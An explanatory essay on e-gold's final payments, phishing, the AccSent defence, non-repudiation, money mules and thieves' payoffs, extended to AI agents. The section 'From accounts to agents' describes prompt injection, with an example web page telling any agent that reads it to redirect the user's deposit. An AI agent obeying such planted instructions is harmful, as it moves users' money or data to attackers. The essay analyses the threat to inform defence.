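# Irreversible transactions and the incentive to attack: from e-gold to AI agents

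## E-gold, its thieves and the question for AI agents

E-gold was an internet payment system that ran from 1996 to 2009 and let users pay one another in grams of gold. Payments were instant and final, so a payer who had made a mistake, or whose password someone else had used, had no routine way of getting the gold back. E-gold was also one of the first payment systems that criminals attacked by phishing, or tricking people into handing over their passwords. Writers on the period tend to link the attacks to the finality of the payments. *E-Gold* (2010), a Stanford University student project, explains that irreversible transfers attracted the criminals and then left their victims without a remedy.

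If that is right, it may also apply to AI agents, programs that can pay, delete, publish and disclose things for a user. Some of these actions can't be undone, which by the same reasoning would make agents tempting targets. But e-gold had other features that might attract a thief, and some of the evidence fits the usual explanation badly.

### How e-gold worked

Douglas Jackson, an oncologist in Florida, and Barry Downey, a lawyer, founded e-gold in 1996. Jackson believed that gold was better money than paper, and wrote the accounting software at night while treating patients by day. According to Kim Zetter's *Wired* feature *The Improbable Rise and Fall of E-Gold* (2009), reposted on L'economista mascherato's blog, he put more than $1 million into the venture over the next few years by draining his retirement accounts, selling his medical practice and borrowing on credit cards.

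Each customer's account balance was a weight of metal. According to Mullan (2014), each digital gram stood for one physical gram. To pay someone, the customer logged in with a passphrase, entered the payee's account and an amount, and confirmed. The company called this a "spend". Its computers moved the grams from one balance to the other, while the metal stayed in storage, at first in safe deposit boxes in Melbourne, Florida, and later in vaults in London and Dubai.

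E-gold's speed mattered as well as its finality, because customers had no time to stop a false payment before it became irreversible. Richard Clayton pointed out in *Insecure Real-World Authentication Protocols*, a University of Cambridge paper on phishing, that bank transfers of the time took several days, so a customer could check a list of recent payments and stop a false one.

People moved money in and out of e-gold through outside businesses called exchangers. A buyer sent an exchanger dollars, by a method such as bank wire or money order, and the exchanger made a spend from its own e-gold account to the buyer's. Someone who wanted dollars did the reverse. A thief usually needed an exchanger too, unless he found a merchant who accepted e-gold for something he wanted. Jim, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, guessed that perhaps 20% of all spends had an exchanger on one side.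 He also noted that a chain of exchangers and banks in different countries made the money harder to trace.

Hardly anyone used e-gold in its first few years. Then, in two months of 2000, customers made some 50,000 transactions, more than in all the time before. By the end of 2001 there were nearly 288,000 accounts, holding about $16 million. At the peak, in 2006, customers transferred about $2 billion a year, while the gold backing their accounts came to some 3.8 tonnes, worth a little over $85 million. The average gram therefore changed hands about two dozen times a year, so people were using e-gold much more to move money than to save it. They could use any name they liked, because the company did not check who was opening an account.

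### Hard money

People in the business called money like this "hard", meaning that nobody is likely to take it back from the person who has received it. A banknote is fairly hard, while a credit card payment is soft because the cardholder can dispute it weeks later and the merchant may then have to return the money.

J.P. May, a commentator on the digital currencies of the time, ranked forms of money from hard to soft and put e-gold third. *The May Scale of Money* (2017), an adaptation by the Steemit user adamgering, puts cryptocurrencies first and cash in the major currencies second, and leaves third place, presumably once e-gold's, empty. Other cash, wire transfers, cheques and electronic transfers follow, with PayPal ninth and credit cards tenth.

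The scale helps to explain why buying e-gold was so slow. Suppose a thief buys gold from an exchanger with a stolen credit card. A few weeks after the exchanger transfers the gold, the real cardholder complains, and the card company takes the dollars back. The exchanger can't recover the gold, so it bears the whole loss. Sellers of hard money therefore either refuse soft money or wait until the payment can no longer be reversed. May complained that putting money into an e-gold account usually took days or weeks when it should have taken minutes. The danger was real. Financial Cryptography's *GP4.2* (2005), a post on the weblog of the payments specialist Ian Grigg, lists a rash of fraudulent transactions from American online banks among the events of e-gold's boom in 1999 and 2000. These banks' interfaces to the interbank transfer network had many security flaws.

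Hard money can also attract thieves who don't intend to rob e-gold accounts, because it is a good place to put what they have stolen elsewhere.

Honest merchants liked e-gold too, because buyers could not reverse their payments. In *Google strives for hard cold cash*, Grigg, posting as iang (2006), put the margins on non-reversible payments at 0.1% to 0.5%, against charges of around 4% to 5% on reversible ones. The ranking is only a rule of thumb. Daniel Nagy, commenting under that post, thought the scale was a bit dated and rated e-gold a bit too highly, and adamgering says his own version is not definitive. Still, everyone in these arguments placed e-gold at the irreversible end of the scale.

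### Phishing before and after June 2001

Phishing today usually works by email. The victim gets a message that seems to come from a bank or payment company, follows a link to a fake copy of its website, and types in a password, which the phisher then uses on the real site.

Phishing is older than its use against e-gold. *Early Phishing* (2011), whose author wrote the hacking program AOHell, dates the first publicly available automated phishing tool to January 1995. That month, AOHell began helping people steal passwords and credit card numbers from users of America Online (AOL), then a large internet provider. Clayton notes that by that year AOL's software already had a button for reporting anyone who asked for a password. An AOL password was not money, and credit cards are at the soft end of May's scale, so finality cannot explain why phishing began and at most explains why phishers turned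 to e-gold so early.

In June 2001 somebody posed as e-gold to collect its customers' passwords. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, calls this the first known case of a phisher pretending to be a financial institution. The attempt failed, as did a second one disguised as an identity check after the September 11 attacks, and in hindsight both look like practice runs.

June was probably not the beginning, though. On March 22, 2001, Seth Gordon, in *someone is spamming with the intent to defraud PayPal and e-gold*, told a mailing list that he had received two emails in the past week, one imitating e-gold's login page and the other PayPal's. He thought the same person had sent both. PayPal ranks far below e-gold on the May scale, so if Gordon was right, this phisher was targeting hard and soft money at the same time. Perhaps any site where a password controlled a balance would do. The evidence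 is thin because it comes from one recipient, but it is first-hand and dated, and it does not suggest that anyone had singled out e-gold because its payments were final.

Spam leading people to fake e-gold sites increased, and by June 2003 James A. Donald was calling it a "sea of spam" in *Maybe It's Snake Oil All the Way Down*. He asked whether e-gold could replace its passwords with cryptographic keys, which customers cannot type into the wrong website, but thought every customer would have to download special software. In April 2004 Grigg found a spammers' email suggesting they had about 400,000 addresses for e-gold and about the same number for PayPal. In Financial Cryptography's *Spammers have stats?* (2004), he doubted that e-gold had that many active users and guessed that its customers' heavier approach to financial transactions made up for their lower numbers.

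### What the thieves took

That summer, in Financial Cryptography's *e-gold stomps on phishing?* (2004), Grigg called e-gold one of the biggest early targets for phishing. He gave the hard-money policy as the reason, since crooks prized stolen e-gold as highly as its libertarian fans prized their own. He wrote that losses to phishing and keyloggers (programs that record what a person types) seemed to be running at "thousands per day", or about a million dollars over a year. E-gold's float, the total value in its customers' accounts, was on the order of $10 million.

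Thieves were therefore taking about a tenth of the float every year. A large bank could absorb a loss of a million dollars (Grigg compared it with guesses of around a billion for phishing losses at mainstream institutions), but e-gold was tiny. Theft was a smaller share of payments than of balances. If the gold turned over in less than a week, as Jim thought, a $10 million float meant more than $500 million of payments a year, and thieves were taking under 0.2% of them. At the slower pace of 2006, the share would be about 0.4%.

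All of this is anecdotal, as Grigg said. He was repeating what merchants and exchangers said about a company that rarely announced anything, and three months earlier he had complained that there were no statistics on these markets. He had good contacts, and perhaps a grudge, from his own time with e-gold. In Financial Cryptography's *Bullion and Bandits* (2009), he disclosed that he had been involved with it between 1998 and 2000 and had left because he thought Jackson was leading it to disaster.

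His explanation of the thieves' motive is a reasonable inference, and the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson later made a related argument about payment fraud in general. But it needs the same care, because final payment was only one of several features of e-gold that might have attracted thieves. Accounts could also be held under false names, a password alone controlled each account, the terms held customers liable for whatever anyone did with that password, and e-gold was growing very fast.

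### AccSent

In the first half of 2004 e-gold introduced a defence called AccSent, short for Account Sentinel. Whenever someone tried to get into an account, the system compared their network address and browser with those of the last authorised visit. If the address was in a different range or the browser was different, the system demanded a one-time PIN. A customer at the usual computer could log in as before, but a thief who had phished a passphrase and tried it from his own machine would also need the PIN.

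Merchants told Grigg that there had been relative peace since May. Nobody would say what proportion of the attacks had stopped, but he estimated around 90%. That figure is also an impression, not based on a count of attacks before and after.

AccSent left payments as final as before, so gold stolen in June was as hard to recover as gold stolen in March. Yet if Grigg was anywhere near right, most of the theft stopped. Finality affects what a successful theft is worth, but thieves also care how often they succeed, and AccSent only reduced their success rate.

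Grigg suspected that AccSent had pushed the thieves towards mainstream banks rather than stopped them from stealing. Clayton made the same point from the banks' side, saying that a bank need only be harder to rob than other targets. If this is what happened, it is a problem for the simple argument that irreversible payments attract thieves, because the thieves would have left a system with irreversible payments for one with reversible payments once the second was easier to steal from.

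The lull in attacks did not last. In April 2007, a phishing email titled *Notification of e-gold account update* appeared on a mailing list for users of the FreeBSD operating system. It imitated e-gold's own notice about one-time PINs, including the warning never to reach the site through links in email, but contained a link to a fake login page.

Malicious software could also get around AccSent without a password. In November 2004 the security company LURHQ (2004) described a program that waited for an e-gold customer to log in as usual, then made a spend to the thief from the customer's own browser. AccSent had nothing to challenge because the address and browser were the right ones. A bug may have kept this version from robbing anyone, but Steven Bellovin (2005), in *the limits of crypto and authentication*, took it as a sign that better ways of checking identity could improve security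 only so much. Grigg (2005) replied that e-gold had known of the general threat since 1998 and had asked someone to look into it, but had dropped the project when it turned out harder than promised. He thought dropping it was a good decision, since the first such programs he knew of had appeared only in the 12 to 18 months before he wrote.

### How final was final?

E-gold's payments were not always final, and in October 2005 its users argued over the limits. A poster called cyphrpunk had written that e-gold first sold non-reversibility as a key benefit, then found that it attracted "Ponzi schemes and fraudsters of all stripes", and eventually had to reverse transactions and freeze accounts. Steve Schear (2005), in *On Digital Cash-like Payment Systems*, objected that e-gold had never claimed its payments were irreversible against a proper court order, and that every reversal he knew of came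 from such an order or a technical fault. cyphrpunk (2005) replied the same day that in the time of investment games like StockGeneration, the company had frozen accounts without waiting for any court, causing a good deal of bad feeling on its mailing lists.

They were partly talking about different things. A reversal puts the gold back in the payer's account. A freeze leaves it with the recipient but stops him from spending it, which is nearly as bad for a thief but doesn't by itself help the victim. Both work only while the gold is still on e-gold's books, so a thief who reached an exchanger quickly could escape them. Courts could also reach gold on the books. Financial Cryptography's *CostaGold case Settles* (2005) reports that in January 2005 a court gave final approval to a settlement over funds seized in the case of another game, CostaGold. E-gold's payments were final in the sense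 that a payer, even one whose account had been emptied, could not undo them by asking.

The investment games are arguably better evidence than the phishing that finality attracts fraudsters, because their operators chose how to be paid. Many were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with the money of later ones. *Digital Gold Offers Liquidity to Dollar-Spooked Investors* (Rasch, 2001) quotes the cryptographer Hal Finney, who observed that several of them used e-gold because their customers could not contest a payment as they could with a credit card. *E-gold* (Mullan, 2016) found that such schemes were a substantial driver of e-gold's business, but also reports that they were common at every digital currency company that did not check its customers' identities. Because e-gold offered both anonymity and finality, it is hard to say which attracted the schemes more.

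In April 2007 a US court unsealed an indictment charging e-gold with money laundering, conspiracy and operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, as *E-Gold E-ndicted for Fronting Child Pornsters, Fraudsters* (Vaas, 2007) reported. The company and its three directors reached a plea agreement in July 2008 that, according to the US Department of Justice, required the business to begin verifying its customers' identities.

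### From accounts to agents

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or making payments. Its user first gives it access to, for instance, a mailbox or a card. The model then decides what to do based on the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. For example, a web page about hotels might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to send the user's deposit to a different account.

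Prompt injection most closely resembles the e-gold attack in which software waited for customers to log in, because neither requires the attacker to have a password. An AI agent already has access to the account, and the attacker gives it a false instruction. A check on where a login comes from, like AccSent's, would therefore not stop the payment.

Agents also do many things besides making payments. A misled agent may delete a database or publish a private letter, and the owner may be unable to undo the damage. What the attacker gains is less clear. Stolen e-gold was valuable because the thief could keep it, but a file that nobody can restore is lost to the attacker too. Does an agent's ability to act irreversibly increase what an attacker gains by targeting it?

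## Non-repudiation, settlement finality and irreversibility

Non-repudiation, finality and irreversibility are different properties, and some are much more useful to a thief than others. People sometimes use the three words interchangeably when explaining what attracted phishers to e-gold. The difference also matters for AI agents. Deleting a file may well be irreversible, but it can't be final in the banking sense because it involves no payment system.

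### Definitions

Non-repudiation is evidence, usually a digital signature, that stops a party from credibly denying an act or message attributed to it. Suppose a company signs an order for a hundred chairs and later denies placing it. The seller can show a court the signature. The contract, not the signature, determines whether the company may still cancel the order.

Settlement finality is the point after which the rules of a payment system no longer allow anyone to revoke a payment. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" and calls it "a legally defined moment". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2024) has the same definition. Whether a payment is final therefore depends on the system's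 rules, regardless of where the money is now.

An action is irreversible if neither the person harmed nor anyone acting for them can undo its effects by any available means. This depends on the facts, such as whether anyone can find the recipient, whether the recipient still has the money, or whether somebody kept a copy of a deleted file. It can also change with time, even when the rules stay the same. For example, a bank may be able to retrieve a fraudulent transfer at noon but not in the evening, after the thief has withdrawn the money in cash.

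### Five payments

Hypothetical examples show that a payment can have some of these properties without the others. Two of the examples take place on a blockchain, a shared ledger copied on many computers.

| Payment | Evidence that the payer acted | Final under the rules? | Can the payer get the money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer signs for a card purchase, and the bank later charges it back because the goods never came | Strong | No | Yes |
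| Someone hands cash to a stranger | Little or none | Yes | Only by finding the stranger |
| A bank transfer becomes final, and the recipient then returns the money | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| A thief makes a blockchain payment with a stolen key | Misleading, since the owner did nothing | Yes | Usually not |
| The participants in a blockchain agree to rewrite its history and so cancel a payment | Strong | Yes, under the original rules | Yes |

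A card payment can be reversed even when the customer admits having signed for it, because card rules allow a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. A cash payment is final as soon as the recipient has the notes, but neither side can prove afterwards that it happened.

Once a bank transfer is final, the payer cannot get the money back by asking the payment system to undo the transfer. The payer can still ask the recipient to return the money and, if the recipient refuses, may still be able to sue. A recipient who returns the money makes a second payment, and the first remains final.

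The original rules gave nobody a way to cancel the payment, so the participants who rewrote the blockchain in effect replaced the rules. The payer's signature still passes every check, and anyone who kept a copy can prove that the payer's key ordered the payment, even though the rewritten blockchain no longer includes it.

An action can also be irreversible without being final. For example, a bank's rules may still allow it to reverse a transfer after the recipient has emptied his account and disappeared. An issuer can sometimes help with losses that a blockchain can't undo. Monerium is a company that issues electronic money on blockchains. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) warns that blockchain transfers are generally irreversible, but says that under certain conditions the company can help a customer who has lost a key to reclaim money it issued.

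### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the signature key secret and gives out the verification key. Software combines the signature key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the key and the message. If somebody changes the message, the check fails. A bank can check its customer's signature but can't produce one, because it never has the signature key.

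Passwords provide much weaker evidence. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, a study of who bears the risk of fraud, point out that a bank must know a customer's PIN, or some value derived from it, to check it, so either side could leak the secret. E-gold's passphrases had the same weakness. The company's own record that someone had entered the right passphrase would have proved little to an outsider, so e-gold arguably never offered non-repudiation in the cryptographic sense.

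A digital signature only proves that someone used the key on the message. To conclude that the owner meant the act, one also has to believe that the owner used the key and knew what the message was. The CPMI glossary similarly distinguishes authentication, which checks where a message came from and that nobody altered it, from authorisation, which is consent to the transaction. A thief with a stolen key passes authentication without the owner's authorisation.

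Bohm and his colleagues thought keys would be easy to steal from the home computers of 2000. A virus could wait for the owner to type the password that unlocked the key. Operating systems also copied memory to disk, sometimes including passwords and keys, where a repairman with the right program could find them. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, describe a neater way to find keys, which the cryptographers Adi Shamir and Nicko van Someren had proposed. Keys look more random than most of what is on a disk, so a thief can search for patches of unusually random data and test only those.

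A smart card makes the key harder to steal by keeping it on the card's own chip and signing there. But the card has no screen, so its owner has to trust the shop's terminal or the computer to show what the card is about to sign. A dishonest terminal could display a small purchase while sending the card something else, such as a new mortgage on the owner's house, to use Bohm and colleagues' example. A separate keypad for the PIN wouldn't help, because the owner would still be reading the wrong document. Bohm and colleagues thought the best answer was a small self-contained device with its own screen, keyboard and processor.

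In this attack, the owner is present and willing to sign something, and the owner's own card produces the signature. The key has not been stolen, and every check succeeds. Signed instructions to AI agents have the same gap between what was signed and what the person meant.

### Who has to prove a forgery

Under English law, as Bohm and his colleagues describe it, a bank that pays a forged cheque has no authority to debit the customer and must put the money back, no matter how good the forgery was or how careful the bank had been. An Act of 1882 codified this for cheques, but the general rule is older. If someone wants to enforce a document against you on the basis of your signature, and you deny signing it, they have to prove that you did.

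Customers can't get out of a cheque just by calling it a forgery, because the bank can produce the cheque and a handwriting expert. Experts do make mistakes. In controlled trials, professional examiners attributed 6.5% of documents to the wrong person, compared with 38.3% for untrained people. Banks tolerated these errors for a century and still made money from current accounts. Since they bore the loss, they could decide which cheques were worth checking.

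McCullagh and Caelli object that "non-repudiation", taken literally, would abolish the right to make such a denial. In law, they write, a person can always repudiate a signature, either as a forgery or as genuine but obtained by fraud or undue influence. Yet one technical definition they quote describes an authentication that "can not subsequently be refuted", and a standard for digital certificates included a bit to mark a key as suitable for non-repudiation. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) attributes this ambition to some engineers and to the marketing staff of companies selling electronic signatures.

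They also compare digital signatures with witnesses. A witness watches a person sign and can later say who signed. A digital signature is checked after the signing, and the check can't show who was at the keyboard.

A milder version of non-repudiation lets people deny a signature but requires them to prove that they didn't sign. Suppose a virus copies a woman's key, sends it to a thief and then erases itself, and the thief signs an order that empties her bank account. Under the rule for cheques, the bank must prove that she signed the order. The milder version instead requires her to prove that she didn't, even though the evidence was erased with the virus.

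Several legislatures were considering such a change at the time. McCullagh and Caelli criticised a United Nations model law that let the recipient of a message treat it as the apparent sender's if the recipient had properly applied a checking procedure both had agreed on. The law made an exception for recipients who knew, or should have known, that the message was false. Australia rejected this approach in 1999 and kept the burden on whoever relied on the signature. In the United States, Froomkin's *Article 2B as Legal Software for Electronic Contracting* questioned draft rules that would ordinarily have made consumers liable when somebody else used their digital signatures fraudulently.

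The two critiques of 2000 differ over the remedy. McCullagh and Caelli think the old rule doesn't work either, because a bank is no better able than its customer to prove who used a key on an insecure computer. They want people to sign only on trusted systems that independent evaluators have examined. Bohm and his colleagues would leave the burden of proof with the bank in the meantime. This seems the better answer to the immediate problem. When neither side can prove what happened, the burden of proof decides who loses the money, and a bank can do more than its customers to make future signatures safer.

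They also explain that lawyers and engineers so often disagreed about non-repudiation because the two groups used the word for different things. An engineer may mean that the apparent signer very probably made the signature. A lawyer may mean that the apparent signer is bound by the signature whether or not he made it, for instance because he accepted a contract with such a term.

Merchants used "non-repudiation" in yet another sense. Broiles (2001), in *non-repudiation, was Re*, complained to a mailing list that supporters of non-repudiation couldn't say which body of law it belonged to. One of them replied that it was a commercial and cryptographic idea, "linked to chargebacks, not legislation". In the card business, a customer who disputes a charge repudiates it, so a payment that nobody can repudiate is one that nobody can charge back. People who say that e-gold's non-repudiation attracted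 thieves probably mean non-repudiation in this sense, which is the same as finality.

### Recovery and reimbursement

A victim of theft can be made whole through recovery, in which someone takes the money back from the thief or his helpers, or through reimbursement, in which a third party such as a bank or an insurer pays for the loss. The two may be equally good for the victim, but reimbursement leaves the thief with the money.

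A money mule is a person who receives stolen funds and forwards them by a payment that nobody can recall. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, give an example based on American banking rules in about 2010. A phisher sends $100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 as commission and wires $90 abroad. At this point the victim is down $100, the mule is up $10 and the phisher is up $90.

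The victim then notices the theft. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if he reports it within two days of discovering it, even if he carelessly wrote his PIN on the card. In the example, the bank restores the victim's full $100 and recovers it by reversing the payment to the mule. The mule has to make up the missing $90 himself, and the phisher is still up $90.

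Mules are often poor, so it doesn't always end that way. Florêncio and Herley also imagine a mule who has received $7,000, kept $700 and forwarded $6,300. If he can't repay the money, the bank is left with a debt it may never collect. The victim gets a full refund in either case, so we can't tell from the victim's losses how much the thief made.

In Britain in 2000, by contrast, customers could bear the loss from fraud. The online bank Egg made customers responsible for any instruction it acted on before they reported a problem, "even if it was not given by you", and set no cap on their losses other than any withdrawal limits. The bank might still recover a payment, but if it failed, the customer had no claim to a refund. Other banks were more generous. HFC Bank's "marbles" service generally limited the customer's share of the loss to £50, and to nothing for internet fraud. FIPR's *Who Carries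 the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, a summary of the study by Bohm and his colleagues, warned that in the worst case customers would be liable even if they could prove the fraud.

Such disputes could be dangerous for the customer. Bohm and his colleagues describe a police constable who complained that someone had made cash withdrawals from his account. His bank insisted that only he could have made them, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won on appeal, after the bank refused to give his lawyers evidence about its computer systems.

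### E-gold's terms

In his 2007 slides *Closing the Phishing Hole*, Anderson summarises e-gold's terms as "acts done with your password are your liability, and all transactions are irrevocable". He contrasts this with American banks, which had to follow Regulation E, and with PayPal, which judged disputes itself and could revoke payments for 180 days.

The first half of e-gold's terms made evidence almost irrelevant. A customer who could prove that a thief in another country had typed the passphrase would still have borne the loss. Contracts like this achieve what people expect of non-repudiation without any cryptography. They are still in use. BitGo, which holds cryptocurrency for its customers, makes them responsible for everything done with their credentials, "whether or not authorized by you".

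The liability term was harsh, but it did not directly enrich thieves, who would have kept just as much if e-gold had reimbursed every victim from its own funds. It could have helped them indirectly, since a company that doesn't cover theft losses has less reason to prevent theft. Anderson blames this effect for some of the fraud at British banks, which had less liability than American ones. However, e-gold did introduce AccSent, so it evidently had some reason to protect its customers even though it didn't have to refund them.

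Irrevocability directly helped the thieves, but the company seems to have regarded it as a selling point. *Corporate History* (2006), a company text reposted on a blog, promises "finality of settlement" and does not mention non-repudiation. In a summary of his research that Schear forwarded to a mailing list (*Ross Anderson paper on fraud, risk and nonbank payment systems*, 2007), Anderson writes that some modern systems offer irrevocable payment without charging enough for the risk, "and this attracts the bad guys".

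E-gold suited thieves because its payments were final and it had poor evidence of who was making them. Better non-repudiation would probably have driven phishers away, even if payments had stayed final. If e-gold had given each customer a signing device with its own screen, there would have been no passphrase to phish. If it had instead kept passphrases but let customers revoke any payment for 180 days, phishers could have entered accounts just as easily, but an exchanger would have been foolish to hand over dollars for gold that the owner might reclaim a month later.

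Finality helped thieves only to the extent that it kept the gold out of reach in practice, and it did not protect them against a freeze. Even at an ordinary bank, where the first payment was reversible, a thief could use a mule to pass the money on through a second, irreversible payment.

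## How the chance of recovery changes a thief's payoff

A thief has less reason to steal if somebody will probably take the money back, if most of his attempts fail, or if he has to share the proceeds with a money mule. A simple formula can combine these effects, but it is only an illustration, and most of the numbers below are invented.

### One attempt

A thief's expected profit from one attempt is

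p × V × (1 − r) × (1 − c) − k

where p is the chance of success and V is the value he takes. The recovery rate, r, is the share of the stolen value that somebody takes back from him or his helpers. The cash-out commission, c, is the share of the rest that he pays to whoever turns it into money he can keep. The cost of the attempt, k, is the same whether or not it works.

Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed, each success brings in $1,000, each attempt costs $5, and the thief needs no helper. The thief then steals an average of $20 per attempt before any recovery.

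| Recovery rate | Thief keeps, on average | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1 | −$4 |
| 75% | $5 | $0 |
| 60% | $8 | +$3 |
| 0% | $20 | +$15 |

The thief breaks even when the recovery rate is 75%. If he also pays a 10% commission, the break-even rate falls only slightly, to about 72%.

A recovery rate of 60% removes four-fifths of the thief's profit but still leaves him a reason to attack. If the cost of an attempt falls from $5 to 50 cents, perhaps because software does the work, a thief who pays no commission makes money at any recovery rate below 97.5%.

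### Recovering stolen cars

The rates of 95% and 60% come from American cars with and without LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that police can switch on after a theft. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises a study of LoJack by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. Auto theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack was introduced. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so every car in the city became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt estimated that three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year.

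Police also made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had LoJack, and in Los Angeles the signals led them to 53 "chop shops", where thieves took cars apart to sell the pieces. Some of the fall in theft may therefore be due to fear of prison rather than the higher chance of recovery.

The formula leaves out punishment and treats each attempt separately, although a thief can often use the same method many times. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) accounts for both punishment and repeated use. In its model, a method of attack is worth the profit from one use, after subtracting the expected punishment, divided by the chance that each use will expose the method to defenders. If each use nets $3 and has a 1% chance of exposing the method, the thief can expect to make $300 before somebody fixes the weakness. Doubling the chance of exposure halves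 this to $150. Repeating the attack doesn't help a thief who loses money on each use.

Thieves in Mexico could tell which cars had LoJack transmitters because Ford installed them in certain new models in four states and advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%. That meant about 119 fewer thefts a year, but thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models in states without LoJack. This displacement therefore offset a little under a fifth of the reduction. Grigg had suspected that e-gold's AccSent similarly moved thieves to the banks.

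Stolen money is harder to track down than a stolen car. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, assumes that thieves take a median of three minutes to first move the stolen money, a figure based on a real case. In the simulation, how much the bank recovers depends on whether the victim reports the theft before the thief has spread the money around.

### The American refund rule

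American banks had a particular reason to keep payments reversible, because Regulation E made them bear most of the loss from unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. If he misses that deadline, he can owe up to $500, according to eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. If he doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it, he has unlimited liability for later ones that an earlier report would have prevented.

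*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that somebody has stolen her debit card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She owes $50 of the $100. She also owes $450 of the $600 if the bank can show that a report on Wednesday would have stopped Thursday's theft.

The rule also covers phishing. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, explains that a transfer is unauthorised if a thief makes it with a password the customer was tricked into revealing. The bank can't remove this protection by contract, so it could not have enforced a liability term like e-gold's.

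As an exception, transfers by someone to whom the customer willingly gave access generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to agents that exceed what the customer intended.

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that a bank bound by this rule can't safely offer irreversible transfers to anyone with a password. If it did, a dishonest customer could send his savings to another account he secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund, doubling his money. Stronger login checks wouldn't prevent this, because he really is the customer.

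Banks therefore make it hard for customers to deny having made an irreversible payment. Someone sending money by Western Union has to appear in person, show identification and sign. A cash machine requires a card and a PIN, and has a camera. If a customer can order a transfer with only a password, the bank needs to be able to reverse it.

This is an inference from the banks' incentives, and Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that they assume banks act sensibly. A bank might tolerate some false claims to offer faster payments. But the argument explains why a thief with a password, and apparently full control of an account, would need somebody else's help.

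### What the mule does

The thief first recruits a mule, often with a story about working from home as a "clearing agent" for a foreign company. He then logs in as the victim and uses the bank's bill-payment service to send the mule money. The bank can still trace and reverse this payment, but American rules generally require the mule's bank to make the money available after two business days.

The mule keeps a commission and sends the rest to the thief through a service such as Western Union. This second payment is irreversible, and because the mule authorised it, he can't claim a refund as the original victim can.

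In Florêncio and Herley's $100 example from the previous section, the bank later took its money back from the mule, but the thief kept his $90. In the formula, c is 10%, and the recovery rate r is zero because the bank recovered $90 of the mule's own money and none of the thief's. It would have been 100% if the bank had reversed the first payment while the $100 was still in the mule's account.

A mule with no savings can still be useful if his bank lets him send the stolen money abroad before it discovers the fraud, in effect lending him the money. Florêncio and Herley point out that this makes mules difficult to manage. If a thief sends too much at once, the mule may be tempted to keep it, and a bank may notice that money is passing straight through the account.

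The thief could open accounts under false names instead, but he would need forged documents and, at American banks, somebody to visit a branch. Banks also freeze such accounts quickly. If each lasted five transfers, he would need a new account for every five passwords he used.

A thief can't easily avoid discovery by taking small amounts. Suppose he wants to take $10,000 in payments of $10. He has an even chance of completing all 1,000 payments unnoticed only if the chance of discovery on each one is below 0.07%.

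### More passwords than mules

Thieves need both passwords and mules, so whichever is scarcer limits how many thefts they can complete. A gang with 1,000 working passwords and ten mules, each of whom can handle one transfer, can rob only ten accounts, even if it steals another 1,000 passwords.

Florêncio and Herley think mules were much scarcer than stolen passwords. Torpig, a network of infected computers, collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year at that rate. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most received only one transfer. At one transfer per mule, criminals would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use all of Torpig's passwords. The technology company Cisco estimated that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one the available mules could handle.

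A shortage of mules would explain why stolen credentials were so cheap. Florêncio and Herley treat 5% of face value as a loose upper limit on the asking prices. At that price, a thief would sell the password to a $1,000 account for $50, which he wouldn't do if he could easily empty the account himself.

Face value is an unreliable measure, however. The security company Symantec found stolen card numbers on sale for a total of $163 million and estimated their potential value at $5.3 billion, so the asking price was about 3% of that. Symantec got the larger figure by assuming that every card would yield $350, the median loss in a survey of fraud victims, rather than by adding up what thieves could take from those cards.

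Symantec also found people offering to cash out accounts for 8% to 50% of their value. If those offers were reliable, someone with a stolen password could hire one of these people and keep at least half of the money, so selling the password for 5% would make no sense. One possible explanation is that many of the offers were fraudulent.

### Thieves who robbed thieves

Herley and Florêncio had already made that argument in an earlier paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*. It studied the evidence on open chat channels where criminals advertised stolen goods. Cheats there, known as "rippers", took payment and delivered nothing. Even a password that seemed genuine might have a dozen other buyers.

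Buyers couldn't check any of this beforehand or get their money back afterwards. They usually paid in e-gold, and the finality of those payments helped criminals keep what they stole but also helped other criminals steal from them.

A buyer who expects to meet cheats will offer less. Sellers who don't cheat their customers then have less reason to use the market, so the proportion of cheats rises. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade. Many of the goods on sale were worthless. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that all genuine numbers pass.

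Herley and Florêncio use another hypothetical example to show how large the effect could be. A stolen card could yield $350, but if banks stop 90% of the fraud, its expected value falls to $35. If the asking price is $3.50, buyers who want to double their money need to get an average of $7 from each card they buy. They would get that average if 80% of the cards on offer were worthless.

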